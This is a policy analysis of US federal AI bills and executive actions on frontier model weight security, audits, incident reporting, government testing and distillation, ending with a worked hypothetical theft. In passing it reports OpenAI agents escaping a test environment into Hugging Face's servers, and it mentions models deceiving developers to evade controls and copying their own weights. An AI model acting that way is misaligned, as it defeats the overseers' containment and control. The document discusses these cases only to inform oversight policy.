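The public might not learn much about how developers protect their weights. Developers may redact their published plans for cybersecurity reasons, as long as they explain the redaction and send the under secretary a full copy. This is reasonable, but it means officials and auditors have to provide most of the scrutiny.

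A developer that violates section 4 faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A full year of maximum penalties would slightly exceed the average yearly AI spending of a company that barely qualifies as large, but would equal about 11 percent of the spending of one that barely qualifies as very large. The Attorney General and any state attorney general who opts in to the system can also ask a court to order compliance.

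### Two kinds of auditor

The bill would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must know about frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer. It would report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its own plan, but would not have to judge whether the plan is any good, so a company with a weak plan could pass every year.

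Very large developers would also have to hire an IVO, which does judge the plan. The deadline would be one year after the under secretary licenses the first IVO with room for a client. At least every six months, the IVO would assess whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

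This test is the closest the bill comes to requiring strong security. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, an IVO could reasonably conclude that protection against ordinary criminals is too weak. But the test weighs risks against benefits, so a very useful model could pass with worse security than a less useful one. A model that posed little catastrophic risk could pass with poor security even if a foreign government badly wanted it.

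After each assessment, the developer and the IVO follow a timetable:

1. The IVO sends its report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, with any corrections it recommends.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or intends to do.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives its opinion on whether that is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a redacted version and sends the under secretary a summary that includes the IVO's opinion.

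The timetable does not require the developer to make the corrections. The developer faces a fine of up to $1 million a day if it hires no IVO, withholds information or misses a deadline, but the list of violations does not include failing to fix its security. A company could receive a report that its weights are easy to steal, reply on time that it plans to do nothing, and owe no penalty. The under secretary's licensing rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might allow the office to require changes. But that phrase appears among the rules for IVOs, and the bill sets no related fine for developers.

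Trahan's office argues that private IVOs are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and can use the same technology as the companies they check. This argument is somewhat persuasive for computer security, where methods of attack change faster than an agency can revise a rule. Several IVOs could also try different tests, and the under secretary could copy the better ones. Illinois has already required outside audits, but without a licensing system.

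This arrangement is weak because developers choose and pay the IVO. If one IVO tests a company's defenses against criminals and another tests them against foreign spies, a company that wants an easy assessment will hire the first. The bill tries to prevent this through licensing. Before licensing an IVO, the under secretary has to find that it is independent of the industry and that its methods are adequate. The under secretary also has to revoke the license if the IVO approves models that turn out to be inadequately protected. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether IVOs are independent. However, the under secretary would usually revoke a license only after a theft, and the bill largely protects IVOs from lawsuits. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

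IVOs would also be attractive targets for thieves, because they would have access to developers' unredacted records and systems. The bill lets a large developer impose security rules on its ordinary auditor to protect cybersecurity and national security. The equivalent clause for IVOs mentions only trade secrets and confidential business information. Weights are trade secrets, so a developer could still protect them, but the broader clause oddly applies to the less intrusive audit.

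IVO assessments might also start late. The under secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules and then has to approve an applicant. Developers have a year after that approval to hire a licensed IVO. If nobody qualified for a license, developers would never have to hire one.

### Reporting a theft

Under the bill, a "critical safety incident" includes unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration. The term also covers losing control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases the risk.

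A developer would have to report an incident to the under secretary within 72 hours of having "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. It would not need to be certain, which matters because confirming what an intruder copied may take weeks. But the deadline doesn't apply to intrusions that nobody has noticed, which RAND thinks often last for years.

The duty applies to every frontier developer, however small. It does not cover failed attempts, so Congress would still lack some of the figures that Representative Khanna requested from developers in September. It probably also does not cover a stolen credential that lets someone use a model without accessing the weights, as in the case of Anthropic's contractors.

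The report must include the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The under secretary can require more details by regulation. The bill does not require the office to pass reports to the NSA or to warn other developers, who may be the thief's next targets. Developers must notify law enforcement only if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, in which case they have 24 hours to do so. State attorneys general can opt in to receive all the reports, so descriptions of developers' security failures could reach dozens of offices.

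Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a separate AI Incident Reporting Act in June 2026. It would give developers seven days to report stolen weights, between the 15 days in the June draft and the 72 hours in the July bill. None of these deadlines would stop the copying, which may take only hours. A shorter deadline mainly gives the government a better chance to investigate while the evidence is fresh and to warn other companies if it chooses, but it leaves the developer less time to prepare an accurate report.

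### When the government can intervene

Section 8 would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The secretary would first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lasts up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. After that, or if the developer does not request a hearing, the secretary can issue a final order based on written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making new findings. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C.

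Violating an order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. A person who willfully violates an order faces up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to $1 million per violation, or both.

An order can depend on "specified safeguards or security measures". For example, the secretary could prohibit a company from running a model until the company moved the weights to an isolated server. This is the only provision in the bill that clearly lets the government require specific protections for weights, and it applies only in an emergency.

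That is a serious limitation for theft. By the time an intelligence agency sees that someone is about to steal a model, the developer may have only hours to respond, far too little time to build good defenses. The bill extends orders to modified copies and to anyone who knowingly helps the developer evade them, but a foreign government running a stolen copy would ignore the orders.

Supporters could reply that "imminent" means less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk. On a literal reading, the secretary could act as soon as such a risk existed, without waiting for a disaster to approach. A court would probably expect more, because Congress would have called these emergency orders and set short time limits on them. The secretary would also have difficulty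 acting on a badly guarded model that nobody was using, because Section 8 covers development, deployment and internal use but not "storage", the word that connects catastrophic risk to theft.

Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through Section 8. This would make it harder for them to improvise, as the administration did when it used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5, though they could still use other laws if they gave a different reason. Developers would gain hearings and time limits, but the government would get no new power to order better security while there was still plenty of time to build it. Bills requiring testing by the NSA would involve the government earlier.

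### The effect on state law

Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting, which expressly includes reports of stolen weights. Trahan's office names California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315 as the laws it has in mind. The section would also bar states from enforcing such obligations, and the sponsors clearly meant it to cover these three laws, even though they already exist and the text says "new."

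The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the June draft with the state laws, so readers can see which duties would disappear.

| | California | New York | Illinois | H.R. 9925 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published plan covering weight security | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Theft counts even if no further harm occurs | No | No | No | Yes |
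| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation per day |

Federal law would be stronger than state law on theft reports. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that under the state laws, an event is a critical safety incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. A spy who copied a model might cause no such harm for years. Under the July bill, as under the draft, the copying itself counts as an incident. The bill requires plans similar to those the states require. Its fines could grow faster, although the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the state laws might allow several penalties on the same day. Federal outside audits would replace those Illinois requires.

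Section 9 has no delayed start, so it would stop states from enforcing their own planning and reporting requirements as soon as the bill became law. But developers would not need a federal plan for another year, and the under secretary would have 180 days to set up the incident reporting system. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying section 9 until the federal duties began.

States would probably still be able to require developers to secure their weights, a power that the June draft would have suspended. Section 9 covers disclosure, audits and reports, but not direct security requirements. California could therefore apparently make a developer encrypt its weights, though not publish its security plan. Developers would argue that such a rule conflicts with the federal system, and the sponsors may not have intended to leave states this power. The June draft would have blocked state laws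 that specifically regulated model development, probably including those that required security during training.

Preemption drew most of the early opposition. The trade groups BSA and the Information Technology Industry Council supported the June draft (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*), while Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO labor federation criticized its treatment of state law. The co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had endorsed the NSA playbook, also objected. Its president, Brad Carson, called tying states' hands "a generational mistake", MeriTalk reported in *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

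### Hugging Face and the November rewrite

The bill's introduction coincided with news that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and cosponsor, almost certainly meant this incident when she said that an advanced system had escaped its developer's testing environment that week. She said in the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that such an event "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

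OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in under the bill as a "loss of control", though the bill does not define that term. But the bill does not specifically require developers to keep their models inside a test environment. The June draft came closer by requiring plans to cover the risks of using a model internally, including the risk that the model would get around an oversight mechanism. The July bill dropped that requirement, although very large developers' IVOs would still examine internal use, and large developers would have to send the under secretary summaries of its risks, normally every three months.

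In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, sought to add language on model containment to the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). He also pushed for a markup in September, when committee members would amend the bill and vote on it. Containment matters for weight security because an agent that can leave its test environment may also be able to copy its own weights or another model's.

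In November, Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and Trahan began to rework the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that she might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Under the new version, developers would have to report more kinds of incidents. They would also have to disclose any work on recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to create more capable AI with little human involvement, and let auditors examine it.

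The biggest change is that federal law would become a minimum, and states could keep or pass stricter laws. On November 19, Trahan released a summary that replaces section 9 with this "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A state could require reports of weight theft within 24 hours, or require every large developer to hire an auditor to judge how strong its security is. Companies would lose the single national rule that had made the bill attractive to them. Someone would also have to decide which law is more protective when, for example, a state has higher fines but counts only thefts that cause harm.

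Trahan had not released the full text by November 29. Unless H.R. 9925 becomes law before this Congress ends, she will have to introduce her version as a new bill. Moran became a co-chair of the House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write AI bills and look into cases where AI systems malfunction or are compromised.

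## Government testing and voluntary standards in other bills of 2025 and 2026

The FRONTIER Act would leave most checks on frontier developers to private auditors. Two other bills would have the government itself test models before release. A September 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would assign the testing to the Energy Department, and a November 2026 bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would assign it to the NSA. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill could require developers to hand over their weights, but it does not specify how the department should guard them. Two House bills of 2026 would instead have NIST develop voluntary standards, which is closer to the Trump administration's approach.

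### Tests at the Energy Department

Hawley and Blumenthal, who had proposed licenses for AI developers in 2023, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), on September 29, 2025. The bill would set up a seven-year testing program for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company becomes a "covered" developer as soon as it takes steps to start training such a system, so the program could apply to models that nobody outside the company has used.

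Developers would have to take part and, on request, give the secretary of energy the materials the program needs, which "may include" the system's code, training data, weights and architecture. A developer that refused could not release the system or give outsiders access to it, and would owe a penalty of at least $1 million a day. S. 5616 had set $1 million a day as the maximum.

The tests would measure how likely a system is to cause or be part of an "adverse AI incident". The definition covers loss of human control, deception by an AI system, threats to critical infrastructure and the risk that a foreign adversary will turn a system into a weapon. It does not list theft, but the department could still consider it, because an adversary would need access to a closed model to use it as a weapon. The secretary's report to Congress would also have to cover systems' ability to copy themselves,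 which is relevant to MIRI's worry about models that steal their own weights. But no provision requires a developer to protect its weights.

The program also would not require a model to pass its tests before release. A developer would only have to take part and provide what the secretary requested. The developer would receive a report on the risks, and the department could recommend ways to contain them.

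The results would mainly inform Congress. Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, including standards, certification and licensing. That system could include security standards for weights, but Congress would have to pass another law to impose them.

### Review by the NSA

Gottheimer was a sponsor of H.R. 3919, the playbook bill that would have had the NSA write advice. Seventeen months later, on November 10, 2026, he and Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would give the agency a say over releases. MeriTalk describes a process with four steps:

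1. The Commerce Department writes regulations for "covered foundation models", in coordination with the NSA, the Defense Department and other officials.
2. Before a developer first releases a covered model, or deploys one it has substantially modified, it gives the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.
3. The NSA has 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to examine whether the model could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.
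4. The developer can generally deploy the model once it has implemented the NSA's recommendations. If the government misses its deadline, the developer can deploy the model anyway.

The review covers what a model can do. Neither MeriTalk nor New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, which covered the announcement in September, reports a separate duty to secure weights. The NSA's recommendations might create one. If the agency could recommend stronger protection for a dangerous model's weights, the developer would have to improve its security before release. That would fix the worst flaw in S. 5616, which would let the government fine a developer for weak security but not hold back its model. A developer might object that the NSA may only recommend changes to the model's capabilities and safeguards, so the Commerce Department would need to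 settle this in its regulations.

It is also unclear whether the NSA would receive the weights. According to New Jersey 101.5, the agency would have "full access", which could mean using the model through an interface, working on the developer's own servers or taking a copy of the file. The type of access would affect the quality of the tests. A thief could retrain a stolen model to remove its refusals, so a model that refuses dangerous requests through an ordinary interface may look much safer than a stolen copy would be. With the weights, the NSA could do the same retraining and measure what the model could then do.

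### A second copy of the weights

Giving the government a copy of a model's weights lets it run better tests, but it also gives thieves another target. Suppose the developer's copy and the government's copy each have an independent 5 percent chance of being stolen in a year. The chance that at least one copy is stolen is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent. If the government's copy has only a 1 percent chance, the total is 5.95 percent. Better security for the government's copy reduces the added risk but does not protect the developer's copy.

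A testing agency might also hold several rival companies' models, so one break-in could expose them all. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises a similar concern about President Trump's voluntary testing order. It warns that concentrating sensitive model details and data on cyber threats in federal systems could attract malicious actors.

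The government might still guard its copy of the weights better than the developer guards the original. The Energy Department and the NSA protect highly classified information, and S. 2938 provides for classified testing, which suggests the department would use secure facilities. But the bill does not require the department to keep weights on an isolated network, limit who can copy them, delete them after the tests or tell the developer about a breach. General laws on trade secrets and federal computer security would apply, but they do not set a level of protection for model weights.

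Trump's Executive Order 14409 does more than the Senate bill to protect what developers share with the government. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. "Appropriate" is vague, but participation is voluntary, so a developer can refuse access until it is satisfied with the terms. Under S. 2938, a developer that held back its weights because it distrusted the department's servers would owe at least $1 million a day, so the bill needs firmer protections than the order.

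The simplest solution is to test on the developer's own servers wherever possible. If government testers need a copy of the weights, the law could require them to keep it in an isolated facility and delete it by a fixed date.

### Why protecting weights does not stop distillation

Even perfect protection of the weights would not stop distillation, which needs only a model's answers. A distiller can collect these through ordinary customer accounts, often opened by intermediaries. Encrypting the weights does not help, because the developer deliberately sends answers to customers. Limits on how much data can leave a server help little. At roughly 4 bytes per token, a billion tokens of answers take up about 4 gigabytes, 1/500 the size of a 2-terabyte weights file, and the distiller can spread them over many accounts. A limit strict enough to make stealing the weights take years could easily let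 the answers through.

Distilling a model is less valuable to a thief than stealing its weights, which provides an exact copy at once. The distiller has to pay for training and may end up with a worse model. But a distilled model can still be dangerous. Just Security points out that the original's safeguards do not reliably carry over, even when its capabilities do.

Just Security also cites testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs the FMF, an industry group. He said that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut the lead to between 4 and 6 months. Foreign developers also make progress independently, and the figures do not show how much of the change comes from distillation.

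The best defenses are at the level of customer accounts. A developer can verify who its customers are, look for suspicious patterns in their prompts and block accounts that seem to be working together. It will sometimes block a legitimate researcher, because systematic testing can look a lot like distillation.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, by 43 votes to 0 after a meeting on April 22, 2026, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The bill would have the Commerce Department identify, publicize and punish foreign companies that carry out distillation attacks. In the bill's findings, Congress would declare that training practices authorized by a model's owner are legitimate and "fundamentally distinct" from these attacks. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) calls the bill a strong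 starting point but says it needs changes to avoid discouraging legitimate research.

H.R. 8283 targets the thief and does not address the developer's own security. H.R. 3919 instead listed the "exploitation of public interfaces" among the means of theft that the NSA should advise on. Sanctions can deter only companies that the government can identify, and Just Security describes proxy accounts as central to the distillation campaigns. In April, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

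A July 2026 bill, described in the Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would give AI developers a legal defense if they cooperated in good faith against theft, distillation and certain other security risks. Developers have good reason to warn each other about distillers, because a distiller blocked by one developer can move to another, but they hesitate partly because cooperating with competitors could get them into legal trouble. The bill would also help against weight theft, because a company that caught an intruder could tell its rivals what to look for, though the bill would not require it to do so.

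### Voluntary standards from NIST

Representatives Pat Harrigan (R-NC) and George Whitesides (D-CA) introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act on October 22, 2026. The bill would have NIST work with industry to define "distillation attacks" and develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them, according to MeriTalk. Whitesides argued that every month China is kept from stealing American progress is a month to build safeguards.

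Even if no developer adopted the standards, companies could use an agreed definition to compare incidents, and Congress could use it in a later law. A broad definition might cover customers who use a model's answers to train a small tool for their own business, while a narrow one might miss a campaign spread over hundreds of accounts.

The bill's timetable is weak because it sets no deadline for establishing the standards. NIST would have 180 days to begin working with companies on model protection, and would have to publish the standards within a year of establishing them, but it could legally spend years establishing them. NIST would also have to decide how much to publish, since a detailed account of how developers detect distillation would help distillers evade them.

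Security standards for weights could fit more easily into the work that H.R. 9363 would give NIST. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, introduced the bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), with four cosponsors on June 18. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later, according to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation at NIST, whose name and duties would be similar to those of the existing CAISI.

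The center would evaluate and improve security measures against seven threats, which closely match the list in section 1512 of the 2025 defense act. Of these, "model extraction" is the closest to theft, but the text does not mention weights. The center would also support voluntary standards for data center and hardware security, which could easily include protections for stored weights. It would have no power to regulate, and developers would decide whether to let it test their models.

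Unlike the playbook bills, H.R. 9363 would require the center to assess whether companies were adopting the standards and what was stopping those that weren't. This information might not reach Congress, though, because it isn't on the list of topics for the center's yearly report.

The center could not publish what developers told it without their consent, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the activities it described. These protections would encourage developers to be candid. But if a company admitted that its weights were on a badly guarded server, the regulators who could order it to fix the server would have to learn about the problem some other way.

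The confidentiality rules protect developers' information from publication and regulators, but they do not cover how the center should protect it from hackers. The center could also share information with similar institutes abroad, except those in adversary countries. A developer that gave the center weights for testing would need an agreement that clearly prohibited sharing them.

The bill would authorize $20 million a year, compared with the $100 million a year for CAISI in the June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act. The center could hire at most 15 experts at special salaries and would close after five years.

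According to the House Science Committee's summary, a related bill, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9333), would create a voluntary system for reporting flaws in AI. The summary does not mention weights.

### The proposed audit of weight security

Cybersecurity Dive reported that the June draft would have had the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit the security measures protecting model weights and the security of open-source software. Knowing how well developers protect their weights now would help Congress choose between voluntary and binding standards.

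The FRONTIER Act dropped the audit, and H.R. 9363 does not revive it. Trahan could put it back when she rewrites her bill.

Congressional committees can request a GAO study without a new law. But the GAO has much stronger rights to see the records of federal agencies than those of private companies. Without new powers, it would depend largely on developers' cooperation, and the developers with the weakest security would have the most reason to refuse. A statute could give the GAO access to developers' records and let it publish general findings while keeping the details in a restricted version.

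### The administration's order and the accord

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, invites developers to submit certain models for up to 30 days of testing but does not authorize mandatory licensing. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might therefore not qualify.

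One of the order's stated aims is to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but it does not tell anyone to set standards for protecting developers' weights. A presidential memorandum three days later came closer to doing so. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the NSA's AI Security Center and several departments to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI. This could include sharing information, joint testing and technical help. The work overlaps with the NSA's task under section 6601, so the same experts could do both.

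The agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework for testing. On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework. The government has good reasons to keep its cyber tests secret, but it could, without helping a thief, publish general rules for protecting the models it receives. Until it does, outsiders cannot judge whether those rules are adequate.

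On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on "super intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists its four commitments:

- internal controls on what models can do and how they behave
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
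- a committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives the reviewers' reports.

The first commitment includes keeping AI systems from unintentionally hacking or accessing other systems. That could prevent one company's agents from breaking into another's servers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. But none of the commitments specifically covers protecting weights from human thieves. An auditor could find that a company's controls work as intended without testing how hard it would be to steal its model weights.

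Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms as partly an instruction to "police yourselves". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also calls the accord voluntary. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. The signatories agreed to keep developing industry standards, which could still add weight security and could later become law.

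### Voluntary or mandatory?

Trump's main argument for limited oversight is the race with China. In May, he canceled the signing of an earlier version of his order and told reporters that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Fortune (2026). The earlier version would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, according to Mondaq.

Delaying a model's release is a drawback. If the American lead is only 4 to 6 months, as Meserole testified, a 60-day review would last a third to half as long as the lead. But the lead would not shrink by that much, because developers could keep training new models and using the finished one internally during the review. The review would also delay distillers, who cannot send prompts to a model before they have access to it, but it would not delay someone who stole the weights.

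The Congressional Research Service says a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers don't take part, the criteria cover too few models, or the review is too short to find the dangers. Mandatory testing fixes only the first problem. The effectiveness of the American AI Security Act would still depend on how the Commerce Department defined covered models and how much the NSA could learn in 60 days.

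Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing is no substitute for national security oversight, and that private testers lack the necessary capacity and security clearances. His argument is convincing for tests that use classified knowledge of weapons or hacking. It is weaker against private security audits, because much of the work of checking passwords, access logs and encryption does not require classified information.

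Obernolte and Trahan argued in June that Trump's order was insufficient and that lasting rules would need an act of Congress. Obernolte also sponsored H.R. 9363, under which tests and standards would be voluntary. The bill is compatible with his argument, since NIST could develop standards that Congress later made binding.

The case for a mandate is stronger for security than for testing. Developers have their own reasons to volunteer for tests. Government experts may find dangerous flaws before the public does, and cooperating may help a company avoid an order like the one that forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Developers have less reason to pay for strong protection of their weights, because customers can hardly see that protection. Yet the bills that would compel developers to act are mainly about testing.

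Congress could let test results determine how well a developer has to protect a model. Some developers' own policies already match security levels to capabilities. Under such a law, if the NSA found that a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, the developer would have to meet a specified security standard before releasing it. The rule would also have to cover models that developers use only internally.

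## The same theft under each text

Applying all six texts to one theft shows how much their wording matters. The cases in this section are invented.

In the main case, a company has finished training a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It has not released the model, but its engineers already use it to write code. The company takes in $500 million a year, has spent $2 billion on AI in the past three years and sells one older model, trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. It has no defense contracts.

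On day 1, the company's security team notes that an old password, with no second check, still opens a server holding a backup of the new model's weights, but nobody fixes this. On day 60, hackers working for a foreign intelligence service use the password to copy the backup. Routine maintenance shuts the server down that night. On day 74, the company finds signs of the copying in its logs.

We assume that each text is in force and that the agencies have written every rule it calls for. This is generous to the texts, since most of them never became law.

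### Is the model covered, and is the thief?

Under section 3(3)(A) of S. 5616, the U.S. Senate bill of 2024, the new model easily meets the threshold of 10^26 operations, but it may not be "accessible to users in the United States", as the section also requires. The older model is too small to bring the company under the bill. A court would probably find that the bill covers the new model anyway, partly because section 3(4) covers developers from the start of training, but the wording is unclear.

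The House's FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) has the same threshold in section 2(12). Section 2(9) also requires that the model be "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". The engineers' work should count as use. If the finished model had been stored unused until launch, the company could argue that the bill did not yet cover it.

H.R. 3919, the playbook bill, sets no threshold and leaves the NSA's director to judge whether the theft of a system would be a grave threat (section 2(g)(3)). Section 6601 refers to "advanced artificial intelligence technologies", a term it doesn't define but which surely includes this model. Under the American AI Security Act, the Commerce Department would define the covered models, so whether this model is covered depends on the department's regulations.

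Section 1513 does not apply, because the company has no defense contract. Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* explains that the framework is for contractors "developing, deploying, storing, or hosting" AI for the Defense Department. Even a leading developer can fall outside that group. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. During such a ban, the department has no contract through which to require better security. If the invented company sold its older model to the department, it would still be unclear whether the contract terms covered a new model that the department had not bought.

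The thief's identity matters only under the two NSA texts. Section 2(g)(5) of H.R. 3919 covers "nation-state actors", friendly or hostile. The enacted wording, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), covers only "nation-state adversaries", a term it does not define. It would probably not cover an allied country's intelligence service. Section 7 of S. 5616 and section 2(7)(A) of H.R. 9925 name no attacker, so they apply to any thief.

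### What did the company have to do before day 60?

S. 5616 imposes the clearest duty. Section 8(c)(1)(B) requires the company to implement the standards that CISA develops or identifies. RAND put multifactor login in SL1, its lowest security level, so almost any standard would have ruled out a server protected only by a password, and the company would have been in violation for all 60 days. Other weaknesses would be harder to judge. If the problem had been a software flaw and the standard allowed 30 days to repair one, the company would have been in violation for only the remaining 30.

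Under section 4(a) of H.R. 9925, the company has to follow its own security plan. If it promised multifactor login on every server that holds weights, it broke the law from day 1. If it promised to fix known weaknesses within 14 days, it was in violation for 46 days. If it promised to fix them "in a reasonable time", lawyers would argue about how many days that allows. The company might owe nothing if neither the plan nor the minimum requirements under section 3(b) covered the problem. A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to keep deadlines out of the plan, even though deadlines make the plan useful to engineers.

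The NSA's advice under H.R. 3919 or section 6601 would probably have warned against forgotten copies of the weights, but the company could have ignored it. MeriTalk and New Jersey 101.5 don't mention any duty under the American AI Security Act that would apply before the company seeks to release the model.

If the company had a defense contract, its duty would depend on the terms the Defense Department wrote under section 1513. The department has to weigh costs against benefits when it tailors the requirements, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). It might excuse a supplier from building an isolated server room on those grounds, but it would be very unlikely to excuse one from adding a second check at login.

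### Could anyone have caught the problem?

Under section 5(a)(2) of S. 5616, the Commerce Department's new office "may" set up ways to verify that developers follow the standards. Section 5(d)(2)(C) would require the office to check compliance during a review before release, but no review has started because the company has not yet told the office that it wants to release the model.

Section 4(c) of H.R. 9925 requires a yearly audit. If an auditor inspected the servers on one random day of the year, the chance of arriving during the 60 days would be 60/365, or about 16 percent. A company in the bill's top tier also gets an assessment from a licensed auditor, or IVO, at least every six months. With one random inspection in each half-year, the chance that one falls within the 60 days would be about 33 percent. Auditors also read old records, including the security team's note, but an auditor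 who found the note on day 200 could only explain a theft that had already happened.

An IVO has good reason to report the weaknesses it finds. Under section 3(c)(2)(C)(iv), it keeps its license after a failure if it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make.

Section 2(d)(1)(A)(iv) of H.R. 3919 would have the NSA visit some developers to learn what advanced AI can do. A visitor might notice the server but could not order anyone to secure it. The NSA's work with companies is voluntary under section 6601. Defense contractors would face an assessment under the department's certification program.

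### Who has to be told, and when?

Only H.R. 9925 clearly requires the company to tell anyone about the theft. Section 4(h)(1) gives the company 72 hours to report, starting when it has enough facts to reasonably believe that someone has copied the weights. If the logs are clear, that is day 74, so the report is due on day 77, when the intelligence service has had the model for 17 days.

The report goes to the under secretary of commerce and to state attorneys general who have opted in under section 4(i). The 24-hour duty to call law enforcement would probably not apply, since it would be hard to show that merely copying a model puts lives at imminent risk. Congress would hear about the theft much later, in the yearly summary of incidents it receives under section 4(l). These summaries start in January 2028 and omit the developers' names.

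Under section 5(h)(3), the under secretary could order a new assessment immediately after a theft from a very large developer. This is useful because a thief who found one forgotten server may have found others. The power does not apply to the invented company, whose revenue is too low for the top tier.

The reports under section 8(c)(2) of S. 5616 do not cover thefts, and the accounts of the American AI Security Act mention no requirement to report them. A defense contractor's duty to report a theft would depend on its contract. The department's standard cybersecurity clause already gives contractors 72 hours to report certain incidents, and the department could extend that requirement to weights.

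### Sixty days at $1 million a day

The maximum penalty is $1 million a day under section 9(d) of S. 5616 and $1 million a day for each violation under section 4(j)(1) of H.R. 9925. For one violation lasting 60 days, the maximum under either bill is $60 million.

That fine is 12 percent of the invented company's yearly revenue, or about 44 days of sales. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. The same fine is about 0.1 percent of $65 billion, or about eight hours of sales.

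Even so, the fine should be enough to make a company change a password. Changing one costs almost nothing, and even a 1 percent chance of paying $60 million is worth $600,000 to avoid. The fine is a much weaker incentive when good security is expensive. Suppose the larger company could close a weakness only by taking all its services offline for ten hours. It would lose about $74 million in revenue, more than the maximum fine, so paying the fine would be cheaper even if the government were certain to find out.

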